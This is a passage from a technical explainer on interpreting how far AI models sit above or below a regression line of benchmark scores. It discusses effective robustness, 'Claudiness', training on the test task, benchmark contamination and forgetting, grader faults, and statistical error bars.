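On a plot with three axes this is a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fit the plane on the logit scale:

logit(predicted accuracy) = *w*₁ × logit(acc₁) + *w*₂ × logit(acc₂) + *b*,

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the two original tests. Least squares chooses the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*, and effective robustness is again the observed accuracy minus the predicted one. They also trained models on mixtures of the two collections, which gave them many different combinations of the two original scores to fit.

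The apparent advantage mostly vanished. Averaged over four new tests, effective robustness fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points for the YFCC models, and from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, another large collection. Predictions also became far more accurate. In the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 percent of the variation in scores on ImageNet-R, a test made up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Adding accuracy on the LAION test raised this to 98 percent.

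Those models were among the ones used to fit the plane, which partly explains why it fits them well. A harder check uses models that were not in the fit. The table shows effective robustness for two such groups, both trained on LAION data. OpenCLIP is a public family of CLIP models. The WiSE-FT models combine a CLIP model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet to keep its robustness.

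| New test | OpenCLIP, one original test | OpenCLIP, two | WiSE-FT, one original test | WiSE-FT, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | +4.7 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | +39.8 | +7.5 | +13.1 | +7.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | +38.9 | −1.3 | +16.8 | +10.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | +6.9 | −1.4 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

An advantage of almost 40 points on drawings disappeared, but some of the other advantages remained. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. They left the question open for WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights of two models, because it is unclear what training data such a mixture corresponds to.

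ImageNet did miss some ability. OpenCLIP recognizes drawings far better than its ImageNet score suggests, and the correction doesn't change its accuracy. The second original test measures some of the ability that ImageNet missed, so the plane now predicts it. But the correction undermines the idea that these models are better in general. They recognize some kinds of images better and others worse, and their advantage on one test goes with a disadvantage on another.

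The correction also needs an original test for each kind of training data, so researchers have to know what every model trained on. Developers of leading language models rarely publish this, which usually prevents researchers from applying the method directly to those models.

### A residual can fade during training

If a positive residual reflected a lasting trait, further training should not easily remove it. Andreassen and colleagues took models already trained on large image collections, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It generally rose, peaked and then gradually faded, even as accuracy kept increasing on both the original and the new test. The peak was higher when the earlier training data was larger and more varied. Models trained from scratch never rose clearly above the line.

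By the end of fine-tuning, the same model had lost all of its advantage on the rebuilt ImageNet but kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Forgetting earlier training doesn't seem to explain why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. A network trained on ImageNet fell from 69 to 39 percent accuracy there while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63 percent, but effective robustness still faded. Keeping ImageNet's class labels or changing the difficulty of the training images over time didn't preserve it either.

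Language models behave similarly. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models. Their original test was SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and their new tests were 15 other question sets. Models that had only instructions or a few examples in the prompt were well above the line for models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training data. For GPT-style models fine-tuned on small samples, this advantage shrank as the sample grew from 16 to 1,024 examples. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that used examples in the prompt, but the two did about equally well on the new tests.

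A residual therefore describes one version of a model and may change in a later version. It can shrink without the model losing ability. In the fine-tuning experiments, it shrank because the benchmark score rose. A model with a residual of zero can still be unusual. After fine-tuning, CLIP had almost no effective robustness left, but it still disagreed with other models about which images were hard more often than ordinary models did.

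### General ability and "Claudiness"

We can't repeat the two-test correction for most language models, but we can look for skills that make some developers' models better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis. The method first finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and repeats this step to find more.

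The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI converted the scores to logits and filled in missing ones from the five most similar entries in the data. The leading component captured about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, with the highest on GPQA Diamond (0.30), the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot (0.29) and a set of competition mathematics problems (0.28). Epoch AI calls this component general capability because a model with a high score on it does well on nearly every benchmark.

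The next component has both positive and negative weights. These are the largest:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
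| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The benchmarks with positive weights require a model to act over many steps, while those with negative weights involve vision or very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

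A little algebra shows what Claudiness does to a residual. Let *g* be a model's general capability and *c* its Claudiness. Its score on a benchmark, relative to the average model, is then roughly

score = *a* × *g* + *b* × *c*,

where *a* and *b* are the benchmark's weights on the two components. Suppose that FrontierMath Tier 4 is the benchmark, OSWorld is the comparison measure, and both have the same weight *a*. For models with no Claudiness, the two scores are equal, which gives the line. For any other model, the residual is

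(*a* × *g* + 0.35 × *c*) − (*a* × *g* − 0.26 × *c*) = 0.61 × *c*.

The residual leaves out general capability, because a more capable model moves up along the line rather than away from it. A Claude model would be above the line here and look as if it had hidden ability, but if we swapped the two tests, it would be below the line and its OSWorld score would look inflated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* similarly interprets its residuals as differences between coding and scientific skill.

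Hidden general ability could still produce a positive residual if something lowered a model's score only on the benchmark. For example, the scoring program might be unable to parse the model's answers. But we should be able to find such a problem by reading the model's responses.

The evidence for Claudiness is fairly weak. Epoch AI compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce, and Claudiness was only borderline significant. Filling in missing scores from similar entries might also make a developer's models look more alike than they are. Still, the pattern fits with Anthropic's known work on models that carry out coding tasks on their own.

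Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations of why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, in which a positive residual may only reflect which abilities a developer worked on most.

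### Is one factor enough?

Work from 2026 gives a mixed answer. *One Capability or Many?* analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks and examined whether the four that represent paid work or tool use measure something separate. The first component explains 79.4 percent of the variance, and the second explains only about 8 percent. In random data of the same shape, the second component would often explain more than that, so by this test there is only one factor.

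The study also tried to predict each of the four benchmarks from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it amounts to about a sixth of the variation the average left unexplained. So some of a model's distance from the general trend follows a pattern shared with other benchmarks, but most of it doesn't. The result also depends on the prediction method. Linear methods, which fitted best, favored three factors, while methods based on decision trees favored the average.

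The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. *One Capability or Many?* cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

Even a single dominant factor may not be an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely reflects model size. When a statistical model separated size from capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting estimates predicted unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date similarly explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Among models of similar size and release date, these trends explain less of the difference in scores and skill should explain more, so a positive residual is more likely to reflect a particular strength.

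### When the advantage recurs

A positive residual on one comparison measure can come from a different mix of skills or training data, or from measurement error. Missed ability is a more likely explanation if the model is also above the line on other independent tests, written by different people and in different formats. Often a model above the line on one test is not above it on others. Taori and colleagues checked whether models that beat the line on artificially altered images also beat it on the rebuilt ImageNet. The correlation between the two residuals was 0.24 for distortions such as blur and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

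The corrected results for CLIP models show why several tests are needed. On renditions alone, OpenCLIP is 7.5 points above the prediction and looks like a model with missed ability. On the other three tests, it is within about a point and a half of the prediction, and below it on two of them. The evidence for missed ability is stronger for WiSE-FT, which is above the prediction on all four tests, though by less than a point on two.

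The test that first drew attention to a model shouldn't count as part of this evidence, because people noticed the model for its high score there. If residuals on different tests were unrelated, an ordinary model would be above the line on all of four further tests about one time in sixteen. But results on similar tests aren't independent. A Claude model that beats the line on OSWorld will probably beat it on OSUniverse too, because both reward the same skill. Those results would still be useful to someone who wants a model to operate a computer. To show a broader ability, the model would also have to beat the line on tests where Claude models usually do worse, such as research-level mathematics or questions about videos.

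Epoch AI suggests a related experiment in which researchers find an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual skill and see whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

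## What besides contamination puts a model below the line?

A model below the line is just as hard to explain without access to its training data. Leaked benchmark questions could put it there, but so could training on other questions of the same kind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimates how much such training contributes to the scores of newer models.

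They ran 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Their comparison measure was training compute, the number of calculations that went into training each model. They fitted

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*.

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing and *C* is the compute. Models do no better than guessing until log *C* reaches *c*, and then accuracy rises in a straight line with slope α. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score, on average, than older ones with the same compute. Because the equation predicts the benchmark score from the comparison measure, θ estimates the average inflation. If the axes were swapped, the newer models would be below the line.

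The date comes from developers' reports, which began to describe new training practices in late 2023. Some developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, added instructions and answers to their models' pretraining data. Others chose the mix of training data that gave the best benchmark scores.

Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 changed these estimates by less than five points.

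### Equal practice for every model

Researchers can't remove practice from a trained model, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved greatly, while newer models gained little. Afterward, the two groups scored within about half a point of each other on both benchmarks.

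They also produced the lead artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data for one pass, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. That lead also disappeared when they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further. A difference in practice can therefore create a gap of the observed size, which equal practice can remove.

The best evidence against memorization comes from changing the answer format. MMLU shows the model four options to choose from. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored without showing the options, by checking which answer text the model gives the highest probability. Newer and older models did about equally well on both benchmarks in that format. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU without the list shrank their lead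 from about 7 points to 0.8. A model that had memorized the answers should have kept some of its advantage in either format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

GSM8K questions have no answer options to hide, so the evidence there is weaker. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. That estimate is still compatible with an average lead of 6 points from leaks or other causes, which is not far below the largest drop on the rebuilt test GSM1k, 8 points. A few contaminated models could also go unnoticed in an average that includes many clean ones. Practice probably explains most of the 19-point lead, but some of the rest could come from leaked questions.

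The remedy also assumes that enough fine-tuning will cancel any advantage from a model's earlier practice. This requires fine-tuning data that suits the benchmark. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, but the fine-tuning data mostly had four, and fine-tuning cut newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers reduced MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

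The choice of fine-tuning material can matter even more for mathematics. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

Wang and Heckel propose a form of practice that needs no training set. The model first learns the answer format from a single solved question. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and the training rewards answers that match the one it gives most often. To check whether this overfits to the questions, they trained the model on one half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

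In published results, fine-tuned versions of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same further training, that lead nearly vanished, though one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, which Wang and Heckel suggest improved its reasoning.

But a vanishing lead doesn't show that either score is free of leaked answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports strong signs of contamination in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, based partly on whether the models could complete a problem when given only part of its text. A fine-tuned model inherits whatever its base model memorized, and practice might bring out the same answers in both.

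Equal practice also makes scores on different benchmarks agree more closely. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks. Afterward, the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, and a single number per model accounted for nearly all the differences in scores. Much of the ordinary scatter around the line may therefore come from unequal practice. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, testing models after the same fine-tuning leads to a stable ranking by their underlying quality.

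The score before practice is still useful. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt note that it shows how a model performs as released, which is what matters to someone who won't train it further.

### Specialization

Developers can also target a benchmark by choosing training documents that resemble it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared ten million documents with more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trained a classifier to find similar documents in a much larger collection. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical. A search for leaked questions would therefore probably find little, even though the documents were selected to match the benchmark.

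A model trained on such documents may learn a subject well, in which case its benchmark score isn't inflated. It should then also do well on other tests of that subject, and fall below the line only when the comparison measure tests something else. The coding-rich Anthropic models, whose science scores are low relative to their coding scores, may be an example. Unlike an advantage from practice with an answer format, an advantage from broad knowledge should remain after all the models get the same fine-tuning, because a short course of practice won't give the other models that knowledge.

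The boundary between leakage and other causes can be unclear. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model, for questions that match a benchmark's in meaning but not in wording. According to the later summary *soft contamination*, such duplicates exist for 76 percent of the CodeForces test set and all of MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Training on duplicates raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points. Scores also rose by up to 22 points on questions from the same benchmark whose duplicates the researchers had held out.

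A model that has seen some leaked questions can learn something about the benchmark's style and do better on the rest, so comparing leaked and held-out questions from the same benchmark could miss most of the effect. The gain usually didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so a comparison with one of those would show a negative residual.

### Answer format

A test's format can put a model below the line even when nobody prepared the model for the benchmark, as probably happened with Phi-2 on MathQA. If the format is responsible, the residual should shrink when both tests use the same format, and it may change sign when they swap formats. If the residual stays the same, it needs another explanation. The reference models also need to be run in the new format, because the line will move too.

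### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best benchmark score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally able and luck moves each score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will then be about 3 points too high on average, or about 5 points too high with 100 checkpoints. Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller for the same number of checkpoints.

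Luck on the benchmark's particular questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so a checkpoint selected for its high benchmark score should fall slightly below the line on every comparison test, including a carefully rebuilt one, and show no sign of memorization. A small leak looks much the same, but the developer could tell the two apart by scoring neighboring checkpoints on both the benchmark and a comparison test. If selection is the cause, the neighbors should have lower benchmark scores and about the same comparison scores. If leaked questions are the cause, the neighbors that trained on them should also fall below the line.

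Few studies directly measure how much selection inflates language models' scores. Epagogy's *Which leakage types actually matter?* compares several kinds of leakage across 2,047 datasets for ordinary prediction tasks. Choosing the best run by its test results caused the largest and most persistent inflation, larger than some errors that textbooks emphasize more. It raised AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, by 0.04, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a reason to take selection seriously, but it doesn't establish how many points selection adds to a score on MMLU or GSM8K.

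### Faults in the comparison test

A model may also fall below the line because of an error in running or scoring the comparison test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that widely used scoring software marked only about 70 percent of MATH's reference solutions correct. They worked with the software's developers to fix the fault in August 2025.

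A fault in the grading software pushes a model below the line only if it affects that model more than the others. If the software rejects 30 percent of every model's correct answers, all the comparison scores fall in proportion and the fitted line falls with them, so the fault doesn't put any model below the line. But if it rejects only the notation that one model uses, that model's score might drop from 60 to 42 percent, which lowers its residual by 18 points. A length limit that cuts off answers, or errors in how a company runs an open model, can also lower a single model's residual.

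Large residuals on only one test are a reason to suspect such a fault, especially if they change with the prompt or the company running the model. Evaluators can check for one by reading the responses. Another check, which takes little effort, is to score the reference answers, which should get full marks.

### How much does exposure raise a score?

A model can also train on leaked questions and gain almost nothing from them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models on text that included exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and held out other questions. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal after the DeepMind model that popularized it.

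| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 15 points for the two larger models. However, developers now often train models on far more than the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter, and further training on new text weakened the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no clear effect at 15 times that amount. The model that forgot questions repeated 144 times in its training data had trained on another five times the Chinchilla amount after the last copy.

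Similar forgetting occurred in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data raised its scores on them by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on two benchmarks, and the difference was no longer significant on the other two.

Complete forgetting seems to require new text. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model kept part of its advantage. Copies spread throughout training had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the beginning or end. They estimate from the training settings that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has probably forgotten what it saw in the first tenth of its training. The estimate doesn't cover later training data.

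*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that also found substantial forgetting. A statistically significant difference remained for questions repeated 144 times, but the researchers attribute it to differences between the groups of questions rather than to memory. Most of the effect clearly fades, though "completely forgotten" may be slightly too strong.

Other experiments show large effects from exposure, which seems to conflict with these results. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive to memorize. The incentive is how much memorizing the benchmark reduces the model's overall training error, which depends on the benchmark's share of the training data, which they call the dose.

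Ten thousand questions from Bordt's benchmarks take up about half a million tokens, so four copies make up roughly 0.013 percent of the 15.5 billion tokens used to train the 774-million-parameter model. Their share of the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 70B would be about a thousand times smaller, but that model also has about 90 times as many parameters, which makes memorizing easier. We therefore can't infer the exact effect on the largest models from experiments with small ones.

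How much contamination raises a score also depends on the kind of answer a test requires. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with up to 344 million parameters on copies of MATH, which requires full written solutions. Up to about 10 copies made little difference, while around 100 brought scores close to the maximum. Slight memorization may be enough to tip a model toward the right option on a multiple-choice test, but it may help less with a written solution, which can go wrong at any step.

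Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought scores back down to the level of models that had never seen MATH, which was close to zero. In Opoku and Banahene's GSM8K experiments, most of the gain remained after rewording. The MATH models were too small to solve the problems at all, so their scores may have depended entirely on the exact text.

When a model sees benchmark data late in training, it has little time to forget it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added three copies of six reasoning benchmarks to a model's fine-tuning data. The model then averaged 53.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for a version fine-tuned on a similar number of clean examples. Its score rose from 21.7 to 40.0 percent on the 2025 AIME competition but did not change on another mathematics competition.

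### Contaminated models on the line

A model that has forgotten the questions can be on the line, and later training can move it below. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small models five copies of GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP near the start of an extra 25 billion tokens of training. Scores jumped at first, but by the end the contaminated models did about as well as clean versions given the same training without the copies.

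They then trained both versions further on clean examples of the same tasks. The contaminated models scored higher again, by 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. The differences are small, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs, but the same pattern appeared in two model families.

The effect on a residual depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on worked solutions helped the contaminated models only on the leaked benchmark, so their GSM8K scores would look slightly inflated compared with their scores on GSMPlus, an edited version of GSM8K. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised their scores on both tests, so part of the advantage would move a model along the line instead of below it.

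This complicates the remedy of equal fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can help a model recall leaked answers, a lead that remains afterward may come from contamination as well as from better ability. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. In the experiments with MATH, fine-tuning on its training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, because they forgot what they had memorized. Scores after equal fine-tuning are therefore more comparable between models, but contamination can still affect them.

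### Looking for exposure directly

A negative residual would be stronger evidence of contamination if a separate check found leaked questions. The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the benchmark, but few outsiders can do this. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers publish no figures on overlap between their training data and the tests they quote.

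Finding overlap with the training data doesn't show that it raised the score. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta compared questions with and without overlap. It estimated high overlap and a sizable gain for HellaSwag and for PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. For Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, it estimated 52 percent overlap but almost no effect on the score. Even the gains are uncertain, because questions that appear often on the internet may simply be easier for models.

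Training with and without the overlapping text is a better test. *Olmo 3* (2025) did this for a late, 100-billion-token stage of training. Removing the overlap clearly lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but not on others. The removed text included the benchmarks' training questions as well as their test questions, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP. Some of the decline may therefore come from losing legitimate practice.

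If a model is below the line and its advantage on the benchmark comes mostly from questions that overlap with its training data, a leak becomes a much better explanation than a general talent for multiple choice. If the model answers those questions no better than others, the overlap adds little evidence of a leak.

Membership tests such as Min-K% Prob don't need the training data. They use the probabilities a model assigns to a text to estimate whether the model trained on it. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and tested three common assumptions behind such methods. On the kind of text used to train language models, the methods often did no better than chance. They also fail easily when the seen and unseen texts differ in subject or date, because they may detect that difference instead.

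A contamination check adds little to a negative residual if it flags clean models almost as often as contaminated ones. Suppose that half of the models with a given residual are contaminated. If a check flags 55 percent of the contaminated models and 50 percent of the clean ones, a positive result raises the probability of contamination only from 50 to 52 percent. If those rates are 80 and 10 percent, the probability rises to 89 percent.

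The compression study's evidence against the Qwen models is stronger than these results suggest, because the study averaged a signal over whole sets of problems and the Qwen models stood out from others on the same text. Deciding whether a model has seen one particular question is much harder. However, training on very similar problems could also produce unusually high probabilities.

A newer method uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell benchmark questions from similar questions that the model has never seen. If the model has memorized the benchmark, its activations might differ between the two groups. But the probe can also pick up differences in the text itself. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that the two groups in WikiMIA, a common test set for these methods, could be separated with about 86 percent accuracy without using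 the model being tested, because the texts came from different periods.

Braun developed a method to correct for such differences, but it failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. These models had seen PiQA questions either 7 or 50 times, and the comparison questions came from a random part of the same benchmark. Only one of four results looked significant (p = 0.0075), and it came from the model with less exposure. Its p-value rose to 0.0745 when uncertainty in the correction was included.

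If a probe like this worked, it could help explain the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k by distinguishing memory of the questions from adaptation to their style. For now, a negative result from such a probe is almost no evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Braun also suggests a simpler check: testing whether a classifier can tell GSM8K problems from GSM1k problems by their text alone. If it can, the two tests differ in some way that could account for part of the gap.

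### Patterns and tests

The table gives the pattern to expect if only one cause is at work. In practice several may act on the same model.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test that could separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions that still affect answers | Negative residual on most comparison tests, including a rebuilt one if the gain is tied to particular questions | Search the training data, then compare questions with and without overlap, or retrain without the overlapping text |
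| Leaked questions the model has forgotten | Little or no residual, though one may appear after fine-tuning | Search the training data and compare scores before and after fine-tuning |
| Training on the test task | Little or no residual on a rebuilt test, but a negative one on tests with another style or format | Give every model the same practice and see whether the residual shrinks |
| Specialization | Negative residual when the comparison measures another skill, but not on other tests of the benchmark's own skill | Use several new tests of the benchmark's skill, written by different people |
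| Answer format | Negative residual only when the two tests use different formats | Run all the models on both tests in the same format |
| Choosing the best checkpoint | A small negative residual on every comparison test, without signs of memorized text | Score neighboring checkpoints on both tests |
| Fault in running the comparison test | A large negative residual on one test, which may change with the prompt, software or provider | Score the reference answers, read the responses and run the test again |

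## How much of a residual is chance or an effect of the regression?

A residual can appear even without a cause specific to a particular model or test, such as leaked questions, practice or unreadable answers. Chance affects every score, and a least-squares fit can leave some models off the line even when no score is inflated.

### Luck with the questions

Suppose that Reference 3 in the five-model example got its 70 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and its 50 percent on a comparison test of 200. Other questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. A score's standard error, its typical distance from the long-run score, is then

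√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. That gives 3.5 points for the comparison score and 1.4 for the benchmark score. An error of one point in the benchmark score moves the prediction by the slope *b*, so the standard error of the residual is

√(SE_comparison² + *b*² × SE_benchmark²).

With a slope of 1, this is about 3.8 points, and the 95 percent range is 1.96 times that, or ±7.5. Reference 3 has a residual of zero, but two other equally good tests could easily have put it five points above or below the line. Most of the error comes from the comparison test because it is shorter. Lengthening it to 1,000 questions would narrow the range to ±4.2, while doubling the length of the benchmark instead would barely change the range.

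This formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Allowing for this, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points instead of 0.44.

The formula can also overstate the error, because all the models answer the same questions. If the 200 comparison questions happen to be hard, every model loses points and the regression line drops too, so part of the error cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually about the same as the variance of one score. Independent errors would make it twice as large. If Wang's result holds on both tests and many reference models set the line, ±7.5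 falls to about ±5.3.

Part of the remaining error comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models that score about 50 percent have to differ by 11 points before the gap is significant, if we treat their errors as independent. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs are an easy way to make residuals steadier. However, the spread between runs doesn't measure luck in which questions were chosen, since each run uses the same ones.

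### The range for an ordinary model

Even with endless questions, ordinary models would not lie exactly on the line, because their skills are uneven. A prediction interval allows for this. It is the range in which a new, ordinary model's score should fall with a stated probability. For a model with benchmark score *x*₀, it is

predicted score ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/*S*),

where *n* is now the number of reference models, *x̄* is their average benchmark score, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The typical residual *s* is the square root of the squared residuals' total divided by *n* − 2. Under the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of ordinary models, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more far from the average. The multiplier *t* is 1.96 for a very large set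 of reference models and higher for a small one.

The five reference models have squared residuals that total 16, so *s* = √(16/3), or 2.3 points, and *t* is 3.18. For Model A, with a benchmark score of 75, the interval is

3.18 × 2.31 × √(1 + 0.2 + 25/1,000) ≈ 8.1

points on either side of the prediction. For Model B it is 8.8 points, because B's benchmark score of 85 is further from the average of 70. A's residual of +12 and B's of −15 are both outside, with p-values of about 0.018 and 0.012.

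These intervals are wide, even though the line passes within two points of every reference model, because with so few models the close fit may be luck. With 34 reference models and the same typical residual, the intervals would be only about ±4.8.

ConStat's bootstrap mainly tests whether a gap is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were sampled. The prediction interval tests whether the gap is unusual among ordinary models, if the new model resembles the reference models and the scatter is about the same along the whole regression line.

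### Able models drift above the line

Measurement error also tilts the line. Let θ be a model's ability, measured from the average model, and suppose that both tests measure this ability and nothing else:

benchmark: *x* = θ + *e*

comparison: *y* = θ + *u*

Here *e* and *u* are measurement errors. They average zero and are unrelated to ability and to each other. Without them, every model would lie on the line *y* = *x*, which has a slope of 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*, which comes to

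λ = var(θ)/(var(θ) + var(*e*)).

The errors in *x* spread the benchmark scores out without making the comparison scores any more different, so λ is below 1 and the line is too flat. The residual is

*y* − λ*x* = (1 − λ)θ + *u* − λ*e*.

The first term depends on ability. If λ is 0.8, models with θ = +1 have an average residual of +0.2, and models with θ = −1 have an average of −0.2. If one unit of θ is ten points, the able group averages two points above the line and the weak group two points below it. The able group therefore seems to have unmeasured ability and the weak group inflated scores, though neither is true.

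The last term shows the effect of luck on the benchmark. With λ = 0.8, five lucky points lower the residual by four points, exactly as five points of inflation would. Adding more comparison tests doesn't help, because each new residual uses the same lucky benchmark score. One remedy is to split the benchmark in half, using one half to pick out suspicious models and the other to calculate their residuals.

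The size of the effect depends on how much the models differ in ability. A score of 50 percent on 200 questions has an error variance of 12.5. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is 400/412.5, or 0.97, and the tilt hardly matters. If the models were all released in the same season and the standard deviation is 6 points, λ falls to 0.74.

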